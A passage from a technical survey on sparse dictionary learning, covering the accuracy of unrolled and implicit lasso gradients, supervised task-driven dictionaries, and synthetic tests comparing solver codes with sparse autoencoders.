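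The encoder's weights can also contain information that the dictionary lacks. Garg and colleagues construct features for which the best direction for reading each feature is almost perpendicular to its atom, while the atoms are all nearly parallel. Linear probes work well on these features, although the restricted isometry condition fails badly. The construction requires vectors with large norms, because if the atoms and probes all have norm close to one, each probe must point in nearly the same direction as its atom.

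Adding a dictionary atom to an activation requires no sparse code, so researchers can test whether a network uses a feature without deciding which encoder is better.

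## Numerical tests of exact and unrolled gradients

Every solver stops after a finite number of steps, so even "exact" training computes its gradients from slightly inaccurate codes. The gradient error depends mainly on whether the solver has found the right support. Once it has, all the common gradient estimates converge quickly, and backpropagating through the solver can give the most accurate one. Before then, backpropagation can give badly wrong gradients. Training on the lasso objective still works well with rough codes. In tests by Malézieux and colleagues, a few dozen solver steps were enough to learn good dictionaries.

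### Three gradients from an unfinished code

Let $F(z, D)$ be the lasso objective for one input, and suppose the solver stops after $N$ steps at the code $z_N$. There are three common ways to estimate the dictionary gradient:

- The plug-in gradient puts $z_N$ into Danskin's formula, which gives $-(x - Dz_N)z_N^\top$. Alternating minimization uses this estimate.
- Full backpropagation differentiates $F(z_N, D)$ through all $N$ solver steps.
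- Truncated backpropagation goes back through only the last $K$ steps and treats the code before them as a constant.

Backpropagation adds a correction, $J_N^\top \nabla_z F(z_N, D)$, to the plug-in gradient. The Jacobian $J_N$ contains the derivative of each weight in $z_N$ with respect to each dictionary entry. The correction vanishes at the exact code, in line with Danskin's theorem.

The earlier one-atom example shows what the correction does. The atom has unit length, $x = 3d$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$, so the exact code is 2. The true derivatives with respect to the atom's length are $-2$ for the objective and $-1$ for the code. The table shows the estimates when the solver stops slightly early.

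| Code | Derivative of the code used in the correction | Estimated gradient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | None (plug-in) | −2.09 | 0.09 |
| 1.9 | −1 (correct) | −1.99 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 | −10 (wrong) | −1.09 | 0.91 |
| 1.99 | None (plug-in) | −2.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1.99 | −1 (correct) | −1.9999 | 0.0001 |

The plug-in error is proportional to the error in the code. The correction cancels this linear term when the Jacobian is correct, leaving an error proportional to the square of the code error, but a wrong Jacobian can make the estimate much worse.

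Malézieux and colleagues prove the same pattern for the full lasso. For solver iterates that have the right support, the error of the backpropagated gradient is at most

$$C_1\,\|J_N - J^*\|\,\|z_N - z^*\| + C_2\,\|z_N - z^*\|^2 ,$$

where $J^*$ is the Jacobian of the exact code and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Once ISTA has found the support, each step shrinks the error in the code by a factor of at most $\rho = 1 - \mu/L$, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda$. The Jacobian converges at nearly the same rate. The plug-in error therefore falls like $\rho^N$ and the backpropagation error like $N\rho^{2N}$, which is almost twice as fast. With $\rho = 0.75$ and 20 steps, these expressions are 0.0032 and 0.0002.

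### A Jacobian that lags behind the code

For outer losses other than the lasso objective, the correction does not vanish at the exact code, so an inaccurate Jacobian affects the gradient even when the code is exact. In the two-atom example with $x = (1, 0.5)$, an extreme case, ISTA with $L = 1.6$ happens to reach the exact code, $(0.5625, 0.5625)$, in a single step. The true derivative of the first weight with respect to the second entry of $d_1$ is 0.5, but backpropagation with the step size held fixed gives 0.31 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.46 after ten.

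If the outer loss is $\tfrac12(z_1 - 1)^2$, the corresponding gradient entry is $-0.065$ after two steps instead of $-0.219$. Implicit differentiation avoids this lag because it uses only the final code.

### Unstable Jacobians

While the support is still wrong, more steps can make the Jacobian less accurate. Malézieux and colleagues analyse the case where the solver has activated all the right atoms and some extra ones. Each step then adds an error to the Jacobian, and because this error comes from the extra atoms, it does not shrink as the weights converge. Later steps reduce the accumulated error only if the active atoms are linearly independent. In 30 dimensions, for example, any 31 active atoms are linearly dependent, so some errors may not shrink at all.

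The test used a random Gaussian dictionary of 50 atoms in 30 dimensions. Each atom was active with probability 0.3, the active weights were Gaussian, and the data included noise with a variance of 0.1. The Jacobians were computed at a randomly perturbed copy of the dictionary, as would happen during training, with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. The reference Jacobians came from 10,000 ISTA steps. Of the 50 inputs, 40% had unstable Jacobians, with errors that grew with the number of unrolled steps. Where the solver had found the support, the errors shrank at the predicted rate.

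Their remedy is to unroll few steps or truncate the backpropagation. Truncation ignores the influence of early steps. This introduces an error that shrinks by the factor $\rho$ with every step included, but it also excludes the steps most likely to have the wrong support.

Truncation works less well for nearly parallel atoms. If two active atoms have an inner product of 0.99, each step removes only about 0.5% of the slowest-converging part of the error. Backpropagating through 20 steps then recovers about 10% of that part of the Jacobian, and recovering half takes 138 steps. Truncation damps the very large derivatives that such atoms produce, much as a positive $\lambda_2$ does.

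Malézieux and colleagues also compared the direction of the estimated gradients with the true one, on simulated data and on patches of a noisy photograph. On the photograph, backpropagation closed up to 20% of the gap between the plug-in direction and the true direction when the solver ran for at most 50 steps. Short backpropagation depths worked best. With longer runs, the backpropagated gradient became unstable and matched the accuracy of the plug-in gradient again only after the solver had found the support.

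### Effects on the learned dictionary

A more accurate gradient is useful only if it improves the learned dictionary or shortens training. Malézieux and colleagues trained on simulated data of the same kind, starting from perturbed copies of the true dictionary, and measured the average correlation between true and learned atoms after matching them. Backpropagation recovered the dictionary better than alternating minimization when both used fewer than about 50 solver steps. With more steps, the two did equally well, but alternating minimization was faster because a backpropagated update took 1.5 times as long.

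With either method, about 40 steps were enough to learn a reasonable dictionary, even though the loss was still far from its optimum. The codes used in training can therefore be much rougher than the final ones, which a researcher can compute afterwards. But these runs started near the right answer, so they do not show that rough codes are enough from a random start.

On a photograph with added noise, training with 20 unrolled FISTA steps took 80 seconds, while standard dictionary learning with 1,000 steps took 600 seconds. Both removed the noise about equally well. The two runs differed in both training method and number of steps, and alternating minimization would also have been much faster with 20 steps than with 1,000. Unrolling becomes unnecessary when the penalty $\lambda_1$ is large, because FISTA then converges quickly.

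The largest application was to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Malézieux and colleagues used six minutes of 204-channel recordings, taken while a person saw and heard stimuli. Each of the 40 atoms combined a one-second waveform with a spatial pattern across the sensors, and the waveform could occur at any time. They unrolled 30 FISTA steps on random ten-second stretches of the recording. The learned atoms included heartbeats, eye blinks and the brain's response to sounds.

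No one knows the true atoms in real recordings, so the learned atoms were compared with 12 important atoms found by alphacsc, an established program that solves for the codes much more precisely. The best settings reached an average correlation of 80% to 90% in about 100 seconds, while alphacsc took about 1,400 seconds. Sampling short stretches probably accounts for much of the time saved, and agreement with another program does not prove that either found the right patterns. Still, the test shows that approximate codes can reproduce most of what a slower method finds in real recordings.

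### When backpropagation is reliable

Tolooshams and Ba reach a more favourable conclusion about backpropagation. They derive the same rates, $\rho^N$ for the plug-in gradient and $N\rho^{2N}$ for backpropagation on the lasso objective, and add conditions under which they hold from the first solver step. In a simulation with 25 steps, backpropagation learned the dictionary faster and more accurately than the plug-in gradient. With 100 steps, the two performed similarly, as Malézieux and colleagues also found.

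The two papers agree on what happens once the support is right, but they make different assumptions about how soon it becomes right. Tolooshams and Ba assume that the starting dictionary is close to the true one, the true atoms overlap little, the codes are very sparse, and every active weight exceeds a known minimum. With a suitable penalty, the first ISTA step then finds the right support with high probability. They keep this support by adjusting the penalty at each step according to the remaining error in the code. They also assume that the Jacobian stays bounded.

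The simulation with 40% unstable Jacobians is far from meeting these conditions. About 15 atoms are active at a time in 30 dimensions, but the theory requires this number to be below the order of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$. The Gaussian weights can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the data contain noise.

Even in Tolooshams and Ba's experiments, backpropagating the lasso loss was often unstable. They left it out of their 1,500-atom simulation for this reason, and it failed to remove noise from photographs when training started from random filters. Backpropagating the reconstruction error alone remained stable in both tests. They attribute the instability to the lasso loss, which does not fully explain it. In dictionary learning, both losses use the same Jacobian, and the lasso loss multiplies it by a vector that approaches zero as the code converges. A bad Jacobian should therefore harm the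 reconstruction loss at least as much.

Malézieux and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing each gradient estimate with the exact gradient of the lasso objective. Tolooshams and Ba do this too, but they also compare each estimate with the direction towards the dictionary that generated the data.

### Evidence from tuning the penalty

Statisticians face the same problem when they choose the lasso's penalty weight by gradient descent on a validation loss. The inner problem is again a lasso, but the outer variable is the penalty weight instead of the dictionary. *Implicit Differentiation for Fast Hyperparameter Selection in Non-Smooth Convex Learning* (Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Jacobian obtained by differentiating ISTA or coordinate descent converges at a linear rate once the solver has identified the support. In the paper's experiments, the Jacobian behaved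 erratically before that point and sometimes moved away from the correct value.

The proof assumes that the exact solution is not at a kink, which is hard to check in advance. It also requires the active atoms to be linearly independent.

Implicit differentiation was faster than differentiating the solver in tests that included a text data set with 632,983 features. One reason is that the solutions are sparse, and the linear system has only one unknown per active feature. Another is that the solver could be replaced with a faster one without any new derivation.

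Their speedup from forward-mode differentiation does not carry over to dictionaries. This method, which updates the Jacobian alongside the sparse code, was about a hundred times faster than backpropagation for a single penalty weight. But its computation grows in proportion to the number of outer variables, and even a 30×50 dictionary has 1,500 of them.

Bertrand and colleagues also bound the effect of stopping early. If the errors in the inner solution and the linear system are both at most $\varepsilon$, the error in the outer gradient is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. This bound and a similar one by Blondel and colleagues hold only when the support is correct, so they don't cover the main cause of instability.

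Approximate gradients can also cause problems for the outer optimizer. In the experiments, L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from successive gradients, did not always converge, and Adam was very sensitive to its initial step size. Taking steps of a fixed length along the gradient direction, and switching to smaller steps when the loss rose, worked better.

### How exact "exact" needs to be

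Most lasso solvers stop when the duality gap falls below a tolerance, because they cannot measure their distance from the unknown exact code. The duality gap is the difference between the current objective and a computable lower bound on the optimum. Bertrand and colleagues used a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ to compare the speed of methods and $10^{-16}$ to compute reference solutions. One version of their tuning algorithm tightened the tolerance from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, because early outer steps do not need precise gradients.

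A small gap does not mean an equally small error in the code. For the lasso,

$$\tfrac12\|D(z - z^*)\|_2^2 \le F(z, D) - F(z^*, D) \le \text{gap},$$

so the error in the code can be as large as the square root of the gap, and larger still if atoms overlap. With a gap of $10^{-6}$, the inequality guarantees an error below about 0.002 for the two example atoms, but only below 0.014 for two atoms with an inner product of 0.99.

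The inequality also gives the tolerance needed to find the support. In the earlier example with $x = (1, 0.06)$, a solver that stops at $(0.9, 0)$ misses the second atom, though its objective is only 0.00005 above the optimum. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ could accept this code, but $10^{-5}$ would rule it out. At $10^{-6}$, the solver cannot miss the second atom if its exact weight is above about 0.002. For atoms with an inner product of 0.99, this threshold rises to about 0.01.

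These figures are for inputs of about unit length, and the tolerance has to scale with the squared length of the data. A small gap also does not guarantee that the solver has removed every unnecessary atom, so it is sensible to check that the support has stopped changing before computing an implicit gradient. A much looser tolerance is enough for the plug-in gradient on the lasso objective, because omitting a weight of 0.01 from the code changes that gradient only slightly.

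### Work since 2022

Recent papers show that unrolled derivatives can be inaccurate for reasons other than a changing support. Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, had already found a similar problem for quadratic functions, which have no kinks. With large solver steps, the Jacobian eventually converges quickly, but its error may first grow for an arbitrarily long time. Smaller steps avoid this initial growth but converge more slowly.

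Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extend the analysis to general smooth solvers whose steps shrink the error by a factor $\rho$. After $k$ steps, the error in the Jacobian is at most

$$\rho^k\,\dot e_0 + k\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma\, e_0 ,$$

where $\dot e_0$ is the initial error in the Jacobian, $e_0$ the initial error in the solution, and $\Gamma$ a constant. The factor $k\rho^{k-1}$ rises before it falls. It peaks after three or four steps when $\rho = 0.75$, and after about 200 when $\rho = 0.995$, the rate for two atoms with an inner product of 0.99.

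The theory does not cover the lasso in general, but the lasso is a quadratic problem when its support is fixed. Even a solver that starts with the right support can therefore produce poor derivatives for a time. This strengthens the case for truncation, which Mehmood and colleagues show reduces both the initial growth and the memory needed.

They also recommend warm starts, in which the solver begins from the solution it found at the previous outer step. This makes $e_0$ small and has much the same effect as truncation. In dictionary learning, a warm start requires storing each input's code until that input comes up again, so it does not help when training uses each input only once.

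*Bi-ZOL* (2026) addresses kinks in inner problems with constraints, where the outer gradient at a kink is a set of possible vectors. It smooths only the derivative of the inner solution and leaves the inner problem unchanged, so unlike smoothing the $\ell_1$ penalty, it keeps the exact zeros in the code. At the kink in the two-atom example, averaging over small symmetric changes in the input would give the second weight a slope of 0.625, halfway between 0 and 1.25.

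*Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) sets separate tolerances for the inner solution and the linear system, each requiring its own amount of computation. This is more flexible than the single tolerance in the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, but the analysis assumes a twice-differentiable, strongly convex inner problem, which excludes the lasso.

Suonperä and Valkonen (2026) depart furthest from exact inference in *Single-loop approaches to nonsmooth bilevel optimisation*. Their method takes only one or a few steps on the inner problem and on the linear system before each outer update, and carries both unfinished solutions forward. They prove convergence for a broad class of nonsmooth inner problems, including some with several solutions, and note that the approach of Bertrand and colleagues requires considerably more differentiability than theirs. They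 tested the method on image restoration with total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. To train a dictionary, it would have to keep a running code and adjoint vector for every training input, which is feasible for a few thousand image patches but much harder for billions of language-model activations.

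## Supervised experiments with task-driven dictionaries

Task-driven dictionary learning uses the implicit gradient to train a dictionary for prediction. On one digit-recognition benchmark, the trained dictionary made less than a quarter as many errors as an unsupervised one. On several other tasks, the gain was small or indistinguishable from noise. Even a large gain shows only that training adapted the dictionary to the label, not that its atoms match the data's features, because atoms that mix those features can predict a label just as well.

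### The task-driven algorithm

Mairal and colleagues train the dictionary $D$ and the classifier $W$ together by stochastic gradient descent. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples, usually 200.
2. Solve the elastic net for each example with LARS.
3. Take the support of each code and solve for the adjoint vector $\beta$.
4. Move $D$ and $W$ against their gradients, then shorten any atom that has become longer than one.

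LARS starts with a penalty so large that the code is zero and lowers it to $\lambda_1$. The code changes linearly between the points where an atom enters or leaves the support, so the solver can jump from one such point to the next. It also maintains a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I$. The system for $\beta$ has the same matrix, so the algorithm can reuse $R$ and solve two triangular systems. Mairal describes $\beta$ as coming "for free", though with $s$ active atoms these solves still take on the order of $s^2$ operations. Factoring the matrix again would take on the order of $s^3$.

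The step size stays constant for the first tenth of training and then shrinks as $1/t$. Mairal and colleagues choose the constant by trying several values for a few hundred iterations and keeping the one with the lowest validation error.

The training problem is not convex, so a bad starting point can lead to poor results. The experiments therefore start with an unsupervised dictionary trained for reconstruction, which is easier to learn. They fit the classifier to its codes, then fine-tune both the dictionary and the classifier.

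### Handwritten digits

The clearest comparison uses two standard sets of digit images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and USPS has 7,291 and 2,007. Mairal and colleagues trained a separate dictionary and classifier to recognize each digit, with $\lambda_2 = 0$, and enlarged the training sets with copies of the images shifted by one pixel. The table gives the test error in percent.

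| Data | Dictionary | 50 atoms | 100 atoms | 200 atoms | 300 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unsupervised | 5.27 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| MNIST | Task-driven | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| USPS | Unsupervised | 8.02 | 6.03 | 5.13 | 4.58 |
| USPS | Task-driven | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

With 300 atoms, supervision reduced the number of misclassified MNIST images from 236 to 54, and of USPS images from about 92 to 57. A task-driven dictionary of 50 atoms also beat an unsupervised one of 300 on both data sets. None of the MNIST dictionaries was overcomplete, since each had fewer atoms than the 784 pixels in an image. Mairal and colleagues note that overcompleteness has not proved necessary for classification, where the code can leave out information that does not help separate the classes.

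These results are now of historical interest, but at the time the MNIST error rate was about the same as a convolutional network's 0.60%, and the USPS error rate was slightly higher than the best published figure of 2.4%.

A second experiment used labels for only a small fraction of the MNIST images. The outer loss was a weighted sum of the classification loss on labelled images and the lasso objective on unlabelled ones. By Danskin's theorem, the unlabelled part needs no implicit derivative. Training started with the lasso objective alone and shifted the weight to classification in ten steps. With 300, 1,000 and 5,000 labelled images, the lowest errors along this path were 5.81%, 3.55% and 1.81%. The convolutional network had reached 7.18%, 3.21% and 1.52%, so the dictionary did better only with 300 labels.

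The earlier paper *Supervised Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the improvement comes from the dictionary or only from the classifier trained with it. Its method puts the classification loss into the sparse coding problem itself, so the objective is joint rather than bilevel and the code depends on the label. To classify a new image, the method has to compute one code for every possible class and choose the class with the lowest objective value. The bilevel version needs only one code per image, because its code depends only on the image.

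After training on USPS, they discarded the classifiers, computed ordinary lasso codes with the learned dictionaries, and trained new linear classifiers on those codes. The error was still far lower than with reconstructive dictionaries, so training had changed the dictionaries themselves in a way that made the digits easier to separate.

### Halftones, paintings and compressed sensing

The other experiments of Mairal and colleagues cover a wider range of tasks, but they say less about what supervision adds.

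Halftoning turns a greyscale image into black and white dots for printing, and inverse halftoning estimates the original from those dots. Mairal and colleagues trained their method on about nine million pairs of patches from 24 photographs. One dictionary of 500 atoms encoded each halftoned patch, and a second, linked dictionary turned that code into a greyscale patch. On eight test images, the method beat the best previous one on six, tied on one and lost on one. Its average advantage was about 0.14 decibels, or roughly 3% less squared error. The paper gives no score for the same system with an unsupervised dictionary, so we can't tell how much the implicit gradient contributed.

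The painting test used eight authentic works by Pieter Bruegel the Elder and five imitations. For each of the 40 pairs of one authentic painting and one imitation, Mairal and colleagues trained a classifier on patches from the other eleven paintings and tested whether it could tell which of the two was authentic. Accuracy on individual patches of 12 by 12 pixels was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, at 54.0% (± 2.3) with a task-driven dictionary and 51.9% (± 1.9) with an unsupervised one. A majority vote over all patches was correct for all 40 pairs with the task-driven dictionary and for 39 with the unsupervised one. This difference is too small to favour either dictionary, especially as the pairs share paintings. Mairal and colleagues point out that choosing between two paintings is much easier than judging one alone, and do not claim to have a forgery detector.

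In compressed sensing, the task is to reconstruct a patch of 100 pixels from a few linear measurements. The measurements can be random, taken along the directions of greatest variance (principal component analysis, or PCA), or trained along with the dictionary. With 20 measurements, the test errors were as follows, as a percentage of the patch's squared length.

| Measurements | Dictionary | Error |
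|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed (cosine waves) | 37.1 ± 1.2 |
| Random | Unsupervised | 35.4 ± 1.0 |
| Random | Task-driven | 34.5 ± 0.9 |
| Trained from a random start | Task-driven | 21.4 ± 0.1 |
| PCA | Unsupervised | 19.7 ± 0.0 |
| PCA | Task-driven | 19.6 ± 0.1 |
| Trained from PCA | Task-driven | 19.4 ± 0.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from better measurements. Task-driven training of the dictionary made a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Training the measurements from a random start gave a worse result than PCA, which suggests that gradient descent stopped at a poor solution.

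Only this experiment needed the elastic net's squared penalty to converge, probably because of the dictionary's shape. The dictionary had 100 to 400 atoms in only 5 to 40 dimensions, so many atoms had to be nearly parallel, which can make the implicit gradient very large. The tested values of $\lambda_2$ ranged from $\lambda_1/100$ to $\lambda_1$.

Mairal later concluded that fine-tuning the dictionary sometimes improves prediction significantly and often allows a smaller dictionary, but that a fine-tuned dictionary is harder to train and in some cases does not improve prediction at all.

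### Predicting cancer survival

Blondel and colleagues tested the method on a small medical data set to demonstrate their software for implicit differentiation. The task was to predict from gene expression in breast tumours whether a patient would survive at least five years. Of the 299 patients, 200 did. The dictionary had only ten atoms, and about half of the weights in each code were non-zero.

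Each of ten random splits uses 60% of the patients for training, 20% for choosing the regularization and 20% for testing. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals computed from the ten splits.

| Method | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised dictionary, then logistic regression | 68.3 ± 2.3 |
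| Logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty | 71.6 ± 2.0 |
| Logistic regression with a squared penalty | 72.4 ± 2.8 |
| Task-driven dictionary | 73.2 ± 2.1 |

The interval for the task-driven dictionary runs from 71.1 to 75.3 and overlaps heavily with those of both plain logistic regressions, so there is no evidence that the dictionary predicts better than using the genes directly. It lies just above the interval for the unsupervised dictionary, which ends at 70.6. These intervals are probably too narrow, because all ten splits reuse the same 299 patients, so their results are not independent.

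The unsupervised dictionary's low score suggests that ten atoms chosen to reconstruct gene expression lost some of the genes' information about survival, and that task-driven training recovered it. Blondel and colleagues stress that the final classifier needs 100 times fewer variables than logistic regression on 1,000 genes, but computing its ten inputs still requires all the genes.

### Later work on supervised codes

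Later researchers applied task-driven dictionary learning to new kinds of data and often replaced the exact solver. *Multimodal Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Image Classification* (2015) extended it to images with several types of input, and *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Hyperspectral Image Classification with Structured Sparsity Constraints* (2015) extended it to images that record many wavelengths. *Learning Multiscale Convolutional Dictionaries for Image Reconstruction* (2020) trained the dictionary and the regression model by backpropagating through ISTA steps, which is unrolling instead of implicit differentiation.

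Later work in image restoration and related fields kept the lasso as the inner problem. *Learning sparsity-promoting regularizers for linear inverse problems* (2024) learns an invertible matrix in place of a dictionary, so there are as many atoms as dimensions, and reports results competitive with dictionary learning. In *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (2026), the layers of an image network are sparse coding problems, and the task loss also trains each layer's penalty weight. A separate term in the loss rewards small codes, because the task loss alone does not particularly favor sparse ones.

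The most direct successors of task-driven dictionaries for classification use trained encoders. Lin, Yan and Tran (2025), in *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders*, combined a supervised dictionary with encoders modelled on a few solver steps, and reached 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.3% on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. A code that recorded only each image's class would allow perfect classification but contain no other information about the images, so high accuracy alone does not make a code informative about the data.

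### Predictive atoms and faithful atoms

A code that records only the class is an extreme case. A dictionary can also predict the label perfectly and reconstruct the data well without containing any of the data's own features.

Suppose two disease processes have perpendicular expression patterns $v_1$ and $v_2$. Every patient has one or both, at strength 1, and the task is to predict how many. The table gives the exact lasso codes at $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ for the true dictionary $\{v_1, v_2\}$ and for a rotated one whose atoms are the normalized sum and difference, $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(v_1 - v_2)/\sqrt2$.

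| Patient | Outcome | True dictionary | Rotated dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First process only | 1 | (0.9, 0) | (0.607, 0.607) |
| Second process only | 1 | (0, 0.9) | (0.607, −0.607) |
| Both | 2 | (0.9, 0.9) | (1.314, 0) |

A linear model predicts the outcome perfectly from either code. It gives both atoms a weight of 1.11 with the true dictionary, while with the rotated one it gives the sum atom a weight of 1.41, ignores the difference atom, and adds a constant. The outer loss is zero either way, so it cannot favour the true features. The usual small penalty on the model's squared weights even favours the rotated dictionary, because the squared weights sum to 2.0 with it and 2.5 with the true one.

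Checking the reconstruction would hardly help, because the squared error is 0.01 or 0.02 for every patient with either dictionary. But neither rotated atom corresponds to a process, and a researcher who looked only at the atom that predicts the outcome would conclude there is a single cause.

Few studies of supervised dictionaries have looked closely at the atoms, whose appearance can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the 2008 work, Mairal and colleagues trained dictionaries of 64 atoms to distinguish patches of two textures. With 30,000 training patches, supervision reduced the error from 19.0% to 14.3%, but they describe the reconstructive and discriminative dictionaries as "visually quite similar". Small changes to the atoms were apparently enough to improve prediction.

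Lee, Lyu and Yao (2022), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning with Auxiliary Covariates*, treat reconstruction and classification as goals that may conflict, and a parameter in their joint objective weights one against the other. In their simulations, supervision helped more when the best dictionary for reconstruction differed significantly from the best one for classification. A large gain in accuracy may therefore be a sign that training has moved the atoms away from those that reconstruct the data best.

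The same paper proves that some supervised models can recover the parameters that generated the data. For models that classify from the products $D^\top x$, a linear one-pass readout, the error shrinks to zero as the data grow. The guarantee is weaker for models that classify from the code, because it allows an error that does not shrink. However, the recovered parameters are products of the dictionary with other matrices. Many dictionaries can give the same product, so recovering it does not identify individual atoms.

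### Labels in sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have recently begun to train SAEs with labels, which raises the same issue for one-pass encoders. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, which trains a TopK SAE together with a classifier that receives only some of the SAE's features. The classifier learns to reproduce the language model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. This makes ClassifSAE better for studying the model, because a feature that predicts the model's decision is at least related to something the model computes.

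Le Bail and colleagues evaluate completeness, causality and interpretability separately. Completeness means that the model makes the same decision when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Causality means that removing a feature changes the decision, and interpretability means that the sentences activating a feature have similar meanings. Across seven language models and four data sets, ClassifSAE produced sparser and more coherent features than the alternatives but came second on causality. They interpret this as a trade-off between interpretability and causality.

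The disease example shows how such a trade-off can arise. If the three kinds of patient are equally common, zeroing the weight of the "sum" atom changes the predicted outcome by 1.19 on average, while removing one of the true processes changes it by 0.67, so a causal score would rank the "sum" atom, a mixture, above the true processes.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, make a good case for using labels when the concept to isolate is known in advance, as it is when someone wants to remove a concept from a model or reduce a known bias. An ordinary SAE may split that concept over several features or miss it entirely. ClasSAE therefore learns a table that assigns features to classes, and rewards the encoder for describing each image with features assigned to the image's class. A feature can be assigned to several classes, so an edit can remove the features exclusive to one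 class and leave the shared ones in place. On ImageNet photographs, the learned table agreed closely with one estimated afterwards from held-out images.

That agreement shows that the assignments hold for new images, but the classes came from the labels. The same caution applies to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which compares SAEs on sentence representations with a known list of concepts, each pairing a word with its grammatical position. TopK SAEs and SAEs trained to match the list both reconstructed the representations well, but the TopK features matched the concepts less closely. A dictionary of these concepts can therefore describe the representations, but good reconstruction is not enough to find it. Neither kind of SAE computes exact codes. Testing whether exact codes would do better without supervision requires data whose true features the researcher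 knows but withholds from training.

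## Synthetic data with known features

When researchers generate data from a dictionary and codes they chose, they can measure how well a method recovers both. In these experiments, a solver recovers the codes well when given the true dictionary but usually helps little when given a trained SAE's dictionary. In small problems, training with solver codes also produced better dictionaries than SAE training. The experiments do not isolate the reason, and the largest had too little data to show whether the advantage would last.

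### The mean correlation coefficient

The usual score for recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $c_{ij}$ be the Pearson correlation, across test inputs, between the weights of true feature $i$ and learned feature $j$. A matching algorithm pairs each true feature $i$ with a different learned feature $\pi(i)$ so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible. The MCC is the average over the $p$ pairs:

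$$\text{MCC} = \frac1p \sum_{i=1}^{p} \big|c_{i,\pi(i)}\big| .$$

The MCC does not depend on the order of the features, because it matches them, or on their scale, because it uses correlation. O'Neill and colleagues also apply it to the atoms, while other researchers match atoms by cosine similarity.

A low MCC on the codes can result from a poor dictionary or a poor encoder, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues report two further measures. The first is the cosine similarity between true and learned atoms, which depends only on the dictionary. The second is support precision, which measures how well the encoder selects features by calculating the fraction of those it activates that should be active.

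Low scores also need a baseline, because the matching pairs each feature with its best partner and even random features correlate a little. In one test with 100 features, a random dictionary had an MCC of 0.30 before training, so a score of 0.4 on a problem of that size is only slightly better than no learning.

### Withheld combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw codes $z$ with at most $k$ active features, give each active feature a weight between 0 and 1, and multiply by a dictionary $D$ to get the input $x = Dz$. Most of their tests use $k = 10$ and 5,000 training inputs. They set the dimension of $x$ with the compressed-sensing formula, which gives 47 for 100 features and about 140 for 10,000. A separate test set consists of feature combinations that never occur in training.

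Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The task is to tell whether the first feature's weight, $z_1$, exceeds 0.5. Suppose the three atoms point 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others. A linear classifier can then be perfect on the training combinations, but on the withheld combination it compares $z_1 - z_3/2$ with 0.5 and is right only 75% of the time. Among the nonnegative weights that reproduce the input $x$, those with the smallest sum are always the true code, even for the withheld combination.

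The main experiments compare these methods:

- FISTA with the true dictionary, which shows what a solver can achieve at best.
- Dictionary learning with FISTA codes, called DL-FISTA.
- SAEs with ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and matching-pursuit encoders.
- FISTA on the dictionary of a trained SAE, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code.
- A linear probe trained on the true codes, which the other methods never see.

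The matching-pursuit encoder never revises a weight after setting it. For two atoms with an inner product of 0.6 and the input $d_1 + 0.5d_2$, it gives weights of 1.3 and 0.32, because the first weight includes part of the second atom's contribution. The exact lasso code at $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ is $(0.94, 0.44)$, with both weights about 0.06 below their true values.

DL-FISTA is alternating minimization with a least-squares dictionary update. The paper's appendix describes this update as a separate step, so no gradient passes through the codes. Minimizing the lasso objective doesn't require that gradient if the codes have converged, by Danskin's theorem. The experiments therefore test training with solver codes but not implicit differentiation.

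### Recovery with more data and more features

With the true dictionary, FISTA stayed accurate at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. Its MCC was at least 0.95 on the combinations seen in training, and a classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on the withheld ones. For the withheld combinations, the paper's conclusion reports a lower MCC, at least 0.83, and describes it as near-perfect.

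DL-FISTA did well on small problems. With 100 features, its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to about 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with up to 100,000 training inputs. The JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the training data increased. Adding dimensions helped all methods, but the SAEs still levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 in settings where FISTA with the true dictionary was almost perfect.

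DL-FISTA lost its advantage as the number of features grew. At 10,000 features, its MCC was only about 0.3, although it did about equally well on familiar and withheld combinations. The paper's results section says that DL-FISTA beats the linear probe on withheld combinations up to 500 features, with an accuracy of 0.92 against 0.83, but its conclusion puts the limit at 1,000.

Prediction can be a misleading test of whether a method has recovered the known features. At 10,000 features, the linear probe's MCC was 0.07, but its best single output still separated the two classes with an AUC of about 0.93.

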